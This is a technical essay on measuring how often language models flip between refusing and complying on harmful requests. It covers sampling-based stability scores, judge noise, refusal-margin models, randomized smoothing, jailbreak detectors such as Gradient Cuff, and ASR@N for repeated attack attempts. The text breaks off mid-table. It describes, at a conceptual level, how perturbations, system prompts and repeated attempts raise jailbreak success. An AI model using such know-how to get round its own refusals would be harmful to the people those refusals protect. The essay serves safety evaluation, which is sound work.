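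The last column is higher than the others partly because it is based on 20 answers instead of five. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of 5% will flip in 23% of tests with five answers, 64% of tests with 20 and 99% of tests with 100. Flip rates therefore can't be compared between studies that drew different numbers of answers, but pairwise disagreement can.

Much of the instability is in copyright requests. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable (a stability index under 0.8), compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests, 20% of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. These figures don't quite match the totals, because they imply 132 unstable prompts in those categories alone and the highest total Larsen gives for any model is 125. Still, the gap between copyright and the other categories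 is very wide, so a headline flip rate of about 25% probably overstates how often these models switch between refusing and complying on requests for dangerous help.

Partial answers also inflate the flip rate. Counting them as compliance lowers the average from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowers it to 11.4%. So for more than half of the prompts that flipped, the model did not fully comply in any of the 20 runs.

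Larsen also tried to use surface features, such as word length and the number of alarming words, to predict which prompts would be unstable. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.73 without any sampling. Anyone proposing repeated sampling as an early warning should check that it beats a prediction based on the prompt's wording.

### Variation from the judge, the server and the reasoning

Some of these flips don't come from the model's choice of tokens. To check the judge, Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label the answers of two of the models again. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers. That sounds high, but both call most answers refusals, and two judges who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 71%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

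$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} \approx 0.62$$

The judges agreed much less often about compliance than about refusals. At least one judge labeled 3,453 answers as full compliance, and both judges did so for 1,417 of them, or 41%. The same share was 39% for partial compliance and 91% for refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judges disagree mostly about borderline answers, and a model that switches between refusing and complying produces more of those, so the drop is not a measure of judge error.

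A judge can also give different labels to identical texts. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 had written the same answer five times, but on only 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. If the Qwen rate held for all 876 prompts, the judge alone would create about 51 flips, compared with the 81 that Larsen observed for Qwen at temperature zero. This estimate is rough, since prompts with five identical answers may not be typical, but it suggests that the judge could account for a good part of the flips that remain at temperature zero. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1. An evaluator can reduce the inconsistency by lowering that temperature, or by having the judge label each answer several times and taking the majority.

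The temperature-zero column of the table is best read as a noise floor, because its flips come from judge noise and the rounding effects that make greedy decoding inconsistent. This floor is about a fifth of the flip rate at temperature 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but about two thirds for Qwen 3 8B. A score computed from Qwen 3's flips would therefore largely reflect judge noise and rounding effects rather than sampling randomness.

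Hosted models also have some baseline variation, even with settings that should fix the output. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran eight tasks ten times with such settings on five commercially hosted models. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave the same outputs every time.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test that asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. At temperature zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in some runs and gave a score of about 17 in others. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its web interface, while the same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that results sampled through one interface may not hold for the other.

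In models that reason before they answer, the reasoning adds variation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares two ways of resampling, using a grader that scores how harmful each answer is. When only the prompt was fixed, the standard deviation of each prompt's scores averaged 0.21 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This fell to 0.11 when the reasoning text was fixed too. For GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so that model's finished reasoning almost always determined whether it would help. An evaluator who reuses the reasoning to save computation and resamples only the reply would miss most of the variation.

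### Why unstable prompts show more compliance

Within each of Larsen's models, compliance and instability are linked, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen takes this to mean that models respond less consistently to borderline requests. That may well be true, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because the two numbers constrain each other, which makes the link partly arithmetic.

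Let $c$ be the share of answers that comply fully. If the model mostly refuses a prompt, the stability index is the share of refusals, which can't exceed $1-c$. Twenty refusals give $c=0$ and an index of 1. With 16 refusals and 4 compliant answers, $c$ is 0.2 and the index is 0.8. With ten of each, both are 0.5. As compliant answers replace refusals, the index falls until compliance becomes the most common label, then rises again, reaching 1 when every answer complies.

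The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, so nearly all prompts lie in the range where the index falls as $c$ rises. Models that refused at random, with a fixed and usually high probability for each prompt, would also produce a negative correlation. The observed correlation is weaker than −1 partly because partial answers can lower the index without raising $c$.

To learn something new, an evaluator has to compare instability with an outcome measured in another way, such as whether a jailbreak works on the same request. Computing the index from half of the answers and the compliance rate from the other half would not solve the problem, because the same constraint holds between the underlying probabilities.

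### What deep sampling adds to a benchmark

In Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, Broadwater asks a language model the same question many times at several temperatures. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where engineers run a component hot to bring out rare faults sooner. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark. Each model first gave three answers per prompt at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Any answer that the judge did not consider both safe and coherent counted as a failure, so gibberish did too.

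Temperature had less effect on failure rates than one might expect. In a preliminary run on other prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In the main test, three of the four models barely changed between 0 and 0.8, and the rate for GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3%. Nearly four fifths of that model's failures at temperature zero were gibberish. Greedy decoding is prone to repetitive loops, so the fall may reflect fewer broken answers rather than safer ones.

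The main claim is that shallow tests hide differences between models. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.989 and 0.978 on the imitation benchmark, where 1 is perfect, but failed 7.8% and 19.5% of the time under deep sampling. Depth alone can't explain the gap, because three answers per prompt estimate the same average as 100, only with more noise. Broadwater's scoring gives a safe answer 1 point, a non-refusal half a point, and a harmful or incoherent answer 0. Under that scoring, the labels from the deep test give about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. With 270 answers per model, the standard error is at most about 0.02, which is much too small to explain the difference between 0.88 and 0.978. Something besides the number of samples, perhaps the judging, must have differed between the two stages. The models may differ in safety, but the comparison does not show that a shallow test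 would have missed the difference.

Deep sampling is instead useful for finding which prompts are weak. An average failure rate of 19.5% could mean that every prompt fails about one time in five or that about a fifth of the prompts fail every time. Distinguishing these cases reliably takes more than three answers per prompt, and 100 is enough. Broadwater reports that the share of prompts with no failures dropped for every model under deep sampling, as it must when each prompt has more chances to fail, but doesn't separate prompts that fail occasionally from those that always fail.

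Adding prompts is usually better than adding samples per prompt for comparing models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studied whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. For Claude Opus 5, going from one to ten samples per prompt on 60 prompts narrowed the margin of error on the effect from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Going from 10 to 60 prompts, with ten samples each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

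Small differences in refusal rate between models can easily be noise. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated four identical models that each answered 100 plain harmful requests once. The highest and lowest refusal rates typically differed by 8 percentage points.

### Whether flipping shrinks with size

Larger models answer factual questions more consistently. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times and called the model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. On general-knowledge questions at temperature 0.3, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of questions, and three with roughly 50 to 70 billion were consistent on 96% to 99%. At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct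 was consistent on 50% and Llama 3.3 70B on 94%.

Some of the gap in consistency between small and large models may have a cause other than size. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training. Fine-tuning can also make a small model consistent. A medical version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on 96% of medical exam questions, compared with 72% for the base model, though a quarter of its consistent answers were wrong.

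In the evidence on frontier models, how often refusals flip depends on how clear the request is. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to help with protein design, running each prompt five times at temperature 0.7. Four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 each refused the 15 openly harmful prompts in all 75 trials.

The other 12 models refused between 1 and 72 times. Weidener and colleagues don't break these totals down by prompt, but each prompt had five trials, so a model that never flipped on any prompt would have a total that is a multiple of five. Only GLM-5, with 55 refusals, has such a total. At least 11 of the 12 models must therefore have flipped on at least one openly harmful prompt. These include large current models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 72 times.

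The perfect scores also need a caveat, because all the Claude refusals on these prompts came from content filtering outside the model. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials. That would be striking agreement between two separately sampled models, and a shared filter is a likely explanation.

Jordan's data cover milder requests. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six production models. Jordan then took the prompts that a model had refused, removed the clearly harmful ones, and asked each remaining prompt four more times. The table gives the share of these prompts that received both a refusal and a non-refusal among the new answers.

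| Provider | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5: 10.1% | Haiku 4.5: 11.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1.9% | GPT-5 mini: 9.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 15.0% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11.0% |

The larger model has no consistent advantage, and Jordan warns against ranking the models by these shares. The two judges disagreed mostly about borderline answers, and different reasonable ways of counting those answers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a share anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%. In Jordan's main experiment, that model also returned word-for-word identical replies in 23.3% of pairs at its default settings, compared with under 0.7% for the Claude and Gemini models. Its low share may therefore come from how OpenAI samples it rather than from firmer training.

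More capable models probably flip less often on requests that plainly deserve a refusal, partly because of filters around the model. On borderline requests, even the largest models still flip. None of these studies samples harmful prompts on a frontier model as many times as Larsen did on small models, so there is no comparable flip rate for frontier models yet.

### How many samples are enough

Larsen's answer depends on taking the majority label among a prompt's 20 answers as the truth. Smaller samples drawn from the same 20 answers then reproduce that label with the following frequency, for Llama 3.1 8B:

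| Answers drawn | Agreement with the majority of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100% (by construction) |

A single answer matched the majority of five answers sampled at the same temperature for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more before a deployment decision.

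That advice suits a benchmark that measures what a model usually does, but early warning requires detecting what it does occasionally, which takes far more samples. If a model complies once in 20 runs on average, a single answer will match its usual behaviour 95% of the time, and the evaluator will miss the weakness each time it does. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require 59 samples.

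The general rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the $N$ answers are independent, that chance is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which this equals 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

| Answers per prompt, none a failure | Highest compatible rate | Chance of catching a 1% failure rate | Cost for 225 prompts |
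|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | $0.02 |
| 5 | 45% | 5% | $0.10 |
| 20 | 14% | 18% | $0.38 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | $1.90 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | $5.70 |

The costs assume the token prices that Broadwater paid. The earlier 14% limit for 20 refusals in a row comes from this formula, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 refusals in a row. Much lower rates may matter for a service with millions of users. Nobody can sample every prompt enough times to detect those rates, so researchers extrapolate from smaller samples to thousands of attempts.

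The difficulty remains when prompts are pooled. If a model refused all of Larsen's 876 prompts in 20 out of 20 runs, those 17,520 refusals would put the *average* failure rate below 0.017%. But the average would also be about 0.016% if one prompt failed 14% of the time and the other 875 never failed. The pooled figure describes typical prompts and can hide the exception an attacker will look for.

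Small samples also produce poor rankings. A score's *reliability* is how closely its values agree when the test is repeated, and a score with low reliability can't predict anything else well. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports a reliability check on very small models, each run with five seeds on 12,148 ambiguous questions that it could decline to answer. The check compares how often a model declined each question in two of the runs with how often it did so in the other three. The rank correlation was 0.99 for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.37 for a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters, which reached 0.53 on different hardware. If a variation score from five samples fails to predict jailbreaks, the evaluator should rule out such noise before concluding that the hypothesis is false.

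Selecting prompts for their variability can also distort their measured compliance rates. The prompts that Jordan chose for their mixed answers had a compliance rate of 42.3% when selected and 23.1% in a fresh run. Jordan attributes the drop to regression to the mean, because some of the prompts had looked balanced by luck. An evaluator who selects the most variable prompts should therefore sample them again before using their scores in a forecast.

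### What the sampling costs

In Broadwater's set-up, one sample takes about 1,800 tokens, half for the prompt and answer and half for the judge. With 225 prompts, taking three samples of each costs about $0.06 per model, and taking 50 costs about $0.95. That is roughly five cents per million tokens, a price for small models. At a hundred times that price, 300 samples of each prompt would cost only about $570. Models that reason at length use many more tokens per answer, so sampling them could cost several times more.

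An evaluator doesn't have to sample every prompt equally. Broadwater found that failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests stopping once they do. Jordan saved more by resampling only the prompts that a model had refused the first time. Screening and resampling together took about 64,000 conversations, compared with 230,000 for sampling five answers to every prompt. This loses little information for harmful requests, because a model that answers one on the first attempt has already failed.

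Red-teaming, in which people try to break a model by hand, costs far more than repeated sampling. Jordan cites a 2025 Anthropic paper whose title mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming. At an assumed $50 an hour, a thousand hours would cost $50,000. Automated attacks are cheaper, but they usually need many attempts per request, often with a second model to write them. Both methods produce actual jailbreaks, while repeated sampling of plain requests doesn't, so the price difference matters only if a red team can use variation to decide where to look first.

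Reading token probabilities takes even less compute. One pass over a 600-token prompt gives the gap between the probabilities of first tokens that begin a refusal and those that begin compliance, without generating or judging an answer. Twenty judged samples use 60 times as many tokens, and 300 use 900 times as many. Where a provider discloses the probabilities, it would make sense to compute the gap for every prompt and sample repeatedly only when the gap is small.

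However, the opening words of an answer don't reliably show whether a current model is refusing. Jordan compared the judges' labels with a simple search for stock refusal phrases at the start of each reply. The search counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the judges counted 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers anyway. The search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model tends to refuse in a conversational tone. An evaluator who relies on the gap would first have to sample some complete answers from each model to learn how its refusals begin.

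## Why closeness to the refusal boundary could predict fragility

A prompt that a model refuses 19 times out of 20 looks closer to failure than one it refuses every time. Rewording the first prompt might also make the model comply sooner, depending on how much rewording shifts its tendency to refuse. A small mathematical model shows the conditions under which this would happen.

### A margin for every prompt

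Suppose the model makes one decisive choice between refusing and complying, and let the refusal margin $m$ be the log-odds of refusing at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides log-odds by $T$, so the non-refusal rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m/T}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m = T\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

An evaluator can therefore estimate the margin from an observed rate. At temperature 1, a rate of 50% puts the model at the refusal boundary, where the margin is zero. A rate of 5% means a margin of 2.9, and 0.1% means 6.9. On prompts that the model mostly refuses, more variation always means a smaller margin.

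The estimate of $m$ is precise only near the boundary. Its standard error is roughly $T/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, which at a failure rate of 5% is about 1.0 for 20 samples and 0.5 for 100. If all 20 samples are refusals, we can conclude only that $m$ is probably above 1.8, and 300 refusals in a row raise that lower bound to 4.6. Sampling at a higher temperature should make larger margins measurable. A prompt with a margin of 6.9 should fail 1% of the time at $T=1.5$, compared with 0.1% at $T=1$.

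Now suppose someone rewords the prompt or changes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. This shifts the margin by some amount. Treat the shift as random, with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The prompt breaks, meaning that compliance becomes likelier than refusal, if the shift towards compliance exceeds $m$. The probability of that is

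$$F = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

### When variation ranks prompts correctly

$F$ depends only on the ratio $m/s$. If every prompt has the same $s$, the prompts with the smallest margins are the most fragile, and the evaluator doesn't need to know $s$. If $s$ differs between two prompts, the one with the larger margin is safer only if its margin is larger by a greater factor than its spread.

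Two more invented prompts, C and D, show how the ranking can fail.

| | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal rate, $p$ | 5% | 0.1% |
| Margin, $m$ | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Spread of shifts, $s$ | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that 20 samples include a non-refusal | 64% | 2% |
| Share of perturbations that break the prompt | 7% | 12% |

Repeated sampling would nearly always rank D as firmer than C, but perturbations break D more often because its spread is three times C's, while its margin is only 2.3 times as large. More samples wouldn't fix this, because even a perfect measurement of $p$ gives only the margin $m$ and leaves the spread $s$ unknown.

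Variation can be useful even if the spreads aren't exactly equal. Suppose that $\ln m$ and $\ln s$ vary equally across prompts and are uncorrelated. The correlation between $\ln m$ and $\ln(m/s)$ is then 0.71, so the margin still ranks prompts fairly well. If $\ln m$ and $\ln s$ have a correlation of 0.5, so that prompts with larger margins tend to have larger spreads, the correlation between $\ln m$ and $\ln(m/s)$ drops to 0.5. If they have a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 0.87. The hypothesis therefore depends on how margins and spreads are correlated in real models.

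There is little direct evidence on this, partly because most tests measure only how often perturbations succeed. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o on 25 perturbations of each prompt. At least one perturbation flipped the outcome for 27.7% of prompts, and the flip rate ranged from 0% for malware code to 16% for text about ransomware. Those rates estimate $F$, and so the ratio of margin to spread, $m/s$. They can't show whether the ransomware prompts had small margins or large spreads. Distinguishing the two would also require repeated samples of the unperturbed prompts.

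Jailbreaks complicate this further because an attacker picks changes that push the model towards compliance. The order of the prompts survives if a jailbreak lowers every margin by about the same amount, but it may not. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) held a set of jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. On Llama 2 7B, one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality. The same personality raised the success rates of two other attacks by only 4 and 0 percentage points.

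Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any of these system prompts, so testing only those requests would have shown no difference between the prompts. But Park and colleagues used temperature zero, where a shrinking margin has no visible effect until the margin reaches zero. Sampling at a higher temperature might have revealed some of the shrinkage.

### Agreement under input noise gives a guarantee

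In one setting, agreement among repeated runs provably implies robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied image classifiers. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the majority class. Suppose there are two classes and the majority class wins with probability $p_A$. Then no change to the image that is smaller than

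$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the majority. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, $R$ is 1.16, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the changed image. The two distributions overlap, which limits how many copies can switch class. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change. A change of length $d$ then lowers the majority class's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

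The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, which may even be random, so it would apply to a language model sampled at temperature 1. But the radius is proportional to the noise in the *input*. If an evaluator sends the identical prompt every time, $\sigma=0$ and the radius is zero, even if all the answers agree. In an extreme case, a model might refuse one exact wording of a request and comply with every other. A million samples of that wording would all be refusals, but changing one word would make the model comply. Adding noise to the input would expose this, because the noisy copies would be worded differently.

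Even with input noise, guaranteeing a large radius takes many noisy copies. If 20 copies all agree, they certify a radius of about $1.1\sigma$ at 95% confidence, while a radius of $4\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, so a single run of the classifier can still be wrong inside the radius.

Errors under input noise can also reveal that a model is fragile. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate under noise to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error. For a flat boundary the distance is again $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate. A rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ puts an error at a distance of 0.23. For the small colour images they used, a typical noisy copy is 5.5 away, so a rare failure under random noise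 implies a much closer failure that an attacker could find. The formula was approximately right for several real classifiers.

This is probably the best precedent for using random tests that take little compute to predict the results of deliberate attacks. It supports testing with random rewordings much more than sampling one prompt repeatedly, because the randomness was again in the input.

The guarantee is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses random deletion as its noise. Suppose a prompt has 20 meaningful tokens, an attacker edits two, and each copy keeps a random five. About 55% of the copies then contain neither edited token, so the edits can't affect them. If every copy keeps all 20 tokens, every copy contains the edits and the guarantee disappears.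 The radius counts edited tokens, so the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who rewrites the whole request as a story.

Other guarantees for text depend on assumptions about the attack. The SmoothLLM defence changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes the more believable assumption that the jailbreak still has a small probability of working, but someone has to measure that probability for each attack.

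### Measuring the slope around a prompt

An evaluator has to look at inputs near the prompt to learn about $s$. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) does this to detect jailbreaks. It samples ten answers to an incoming prompt and blocks the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise it adds small random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model. It does this ten times and samples ten answers each time. It uses the differences to estimate how steeply the non-refusal rate changes around the prompt, and blocks the prompt if the slope is too steep.

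The margin model shows what this slope contains. Writing $\nabla$ for the rate of change as the input moves,

$$\lVert\nabla p\rVert = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert.$$

The slope is the Bernoulli variance multiplied by the sensitivity of the margin, divided by the temperature. For small amounts of noise, $s$ is proportional to that sensitivity. Up to a constant factor, Gradient Cuff therefore measures the product of $s$, which repeated sampling misses, and the Bernoulli variance, which it already gives.

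| Model | Step | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sampling alone | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Sampling and slope | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | Sampling alone | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Sampling and slope | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gain is large, but it doesn't prove that sensitivity matters, because the measured slope also rises with plain variation. Sampling noise can inflate the slope further. When $p$ is one half, two estimates of the same rate from ten answers each typically differ by 0.22. Hu and colleagues divide such differences by a noise scale of 0.02, which gives a slope of about 11 even if the true slope is zero. A harmless prompt that the model always answers has no such noise. Some of the jailbreaks that the second step caught may therefore have been flagged only because the model sometimes refused them. A fair comparison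 would give the sampling step all 110 answers and a stricter cut-off.

Hu and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade the method. One attack cut the share of prompts blocked on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of attack and model, the share changed by at most about 5 points. Both models tested are long superseded, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

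For a firmly refused prompt such as D, the slope is almost zero because $p(1-p)$ is only 0.001. Larger changes are more informative. Under the assumptions above, 20 random rewordings of D with one answer each would produce at least one non-refusal about 94% of the time, compared with 2% for 20 repeats of the original. The rewording figure for C is also about 94%, so the rewording test would not rank D as much safer than C.

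### A test that separates completions from inputs

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) comes closest to testing the margin model. Biroli created many versions of each harmful request by adding random noise to its internal representation, then sampled many answers to each version. For the two main models, Biroli used 400 requests, 100 versions of each and 300 answers per version.

The model fitted to these data gives the probability of an unsafe answer to version $a$ of request $b$ as

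$$p_{b,a} = e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T},$$

with a cap at 1. The baseline barrier $\alpha_b$ is common to all versions of a request. The extra barrier $\eta_{b,a}$ differs between versions and follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\beta_b$. Biroli calls $\beta_b$ the request's susceptibility, and a higher value means smaller extra barriers.

The total variance of the outcomes for one request splits into two parts:

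$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = E_a\big[p_a(1-p_a)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_a(p_a).$$

Repeated sampling measures the first part, variation between answers to the same input, but can't detect the second, variation between inputs. For a typical request to Qwen 2.5 3B, the average unsafe rate was 4.9%, and Biroli's fitted values put only about 11% of the variance in the second part. That 11% still gives the rate a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across versions of the request, which is more than its average. Sampling one version 300 times therefore gives a good estimate of that version's rate but much less information about the next version's.

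The correlation between baseline barrier and susceptibility shows how the two kinds of weakness go together.

| Model | All requests | Only requests with enough unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.46 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before safety training | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.48 | +0.48 |

In four of the five models, the correlation over all requests is negative, so requests with a high baseline barrier also tend to have high extra barriers. This mostly supports the hypothesis, because a request that is hard to break in one respect is usually hard to break in the other. But the extra barriers of such requests also vary more between versions, so any one version predicts the others less well.

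The negative correlations are not very secure. Gemma's is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the last column, which leaves out requests with fewer than three unsafe answers, three of the four shrink to nearly zero or change sign. Biroli reasonably prefers the fit to all requests, because dropping the hardest ones distorts the results, but the Llama result still depends heavily on requests that produced almost no data.

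The one positive correlation is probably due to the judge. When Biroli had a stricter judge label the same answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, the correlation changed from +0.48 to −0.24. In a hand check of 500 answers, only 14% of those flagged by the original judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter one.

Biroli's fitted values also imply a correlation between a request's baseline barrier and its overall barrier, which averages over all versions of the request. The correlation ranges from roughly 0.75 for Llama to 0.99 for Gemma. It is high partly because the overall barrier includes the baseline, so it is weaker support for forecasting fragility from a single number than it appears. More importantly, the baseline barrier is what remains in the version most favourable to an attacker, not the margin of the plain request, so an evaluator who samples only the plain request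 doesn't measure it.

The experiment does contradict the margin model on temperature. For firmly refused prompts, that model reduces to $p\approx e^{-m/T}$, so the whole barrier should shrink as temperature rises. Biroli repeated the measurements on 100 requests at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and found that only the extra barrier scaled this way, while the baseline barrier stayed constant. Keeping the baseline fixed made predictions 3.7 to 7.5 times more accurate. With the average baseline barrier of Qwen 2.5 3B, an input that fails 0.1% of the time at temperature 1 should fail about 0.5% at 1.5, rather than the 1% calculated earlier. Sampling at high temperature still helps reveal weak prompts, but the margins calculated from it will be too large.

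### Reading the margin inside the model

Sampling a model can't measure large margins, but its logits might. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) compared the highest logits among refusing and complying first tokens on 520 harmful requests. The median gaps in three small models were 1.5, 12.7 and 14.8, and the models opened with a refusal token on 92% to 99% of the requests. A gap of 12.7 means the top refusing token is more than 300,000 times as likely as the top complying one. If the first token determined whether the model refused, repeated sampling would show no variation on a typical request to two of these models, and could rank only the few weakest refusals.

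The first token is a good but incomplete indicator of refusal in some current open models. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the token "I" opens the large majority of refusals from Llama 3.1 8B to questions about dangerous knowledge, and almost none of its compliant answers. But *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compares requests a model refused with jailbreak versions it answered, and in about 10% of the pairs both replies began with the same word. A margin computed from the first token would miss many of those failures.

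In models that reason before replying, whether the reply will be a refusal also seems to be determined early, even though the first words don't reveal it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning in four open models. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A probe given only that token's text was near chance.

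Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled several final answers from that point. The answers mostly agreed, with an average variance below a fifth of the maximum. This fits the earlier finding that fixing the reasoning text removes much of the variation. It also means that part of the margin model still holds for these models if the "one decisive choice" is the opening stretch of reasoning instead of a single token.

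A probe of this kind may measure how harmful the request looks rather than how close the model is to complying. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates the two by using only harmful requests. The model refused 41 of the 70 and answered 29. The best single direction in the hidden states distinguished refused from answered requests with an AUROC of only 0.73, while a probe that used the whole hidden state reached 0.85. Both figures are uncertain with only 70 requests. If they are accurate, a readout along one direction misses some of the information that predicts refusal, and the same perturbation could have very different effects on two prompts with the same reading.

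A model's internal signal of harm also changes over the course of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted later in an answer, the hidden states at that marker separate harmful from harmless content more clearly the longer the answer runs. The signal can therefore grow stronger while the text continues to comply, and a margin measured only at the start would miss that change.

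Biroli's probe comes nearest to measuring $s$. It used the hidden state at the end of a noisy prompt to predict how far that version's unsafe rate was above or below the average for the same request. It explained 67% to 76% of the variance in three of the safety-trained models, but only 19% in Gemma, where the versions differed less and sampling noise accounted for most of the differences that Biroli measured. A developer with such a probe could run 20 rewordings of a prompt through the model once each and estimate the spread without sampling any answers. Biroli trained and tested the probe on random noise, however, so its accuracy on real rewordings is unknown.

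## Predicting the success of repeated attempts

When a user repeats the same harmful request, the risk depends on how often the model complies with that exact wording, not on how far a rewording would shift the refusal margin. Repeated sampling measures that rate directly, so it should predict this kind of failure better than any other. It does so for requests whose sampled responses visibly vary, but most of the eventual failures can come from requests whose samples show no variation.

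### From failure rates to ASR@N

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one attempt at request $i$ gets a harmful answer. This equals the non-refusal rate if every non-refusal is harmful, and is lower otherwise. If the attempts are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. The *attack success rate at N*, or ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. For $K$ requests its expected value is

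$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

In an invented set of 100 requests, ten are weak, with a success probability of $p=0.3$ per attempt, and ninety are firm, with $p=0.001$. The table shows how many requests succeed at least once, on average. Its last column shows how well the Bernoulli variance, measured from 20 samples of each request, predicts which ones do.

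| Attempts | Weak requests that fall (of 10) | Firm requests that fall (of 90) | ASR@N | AUROC of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3% | 0.95 |
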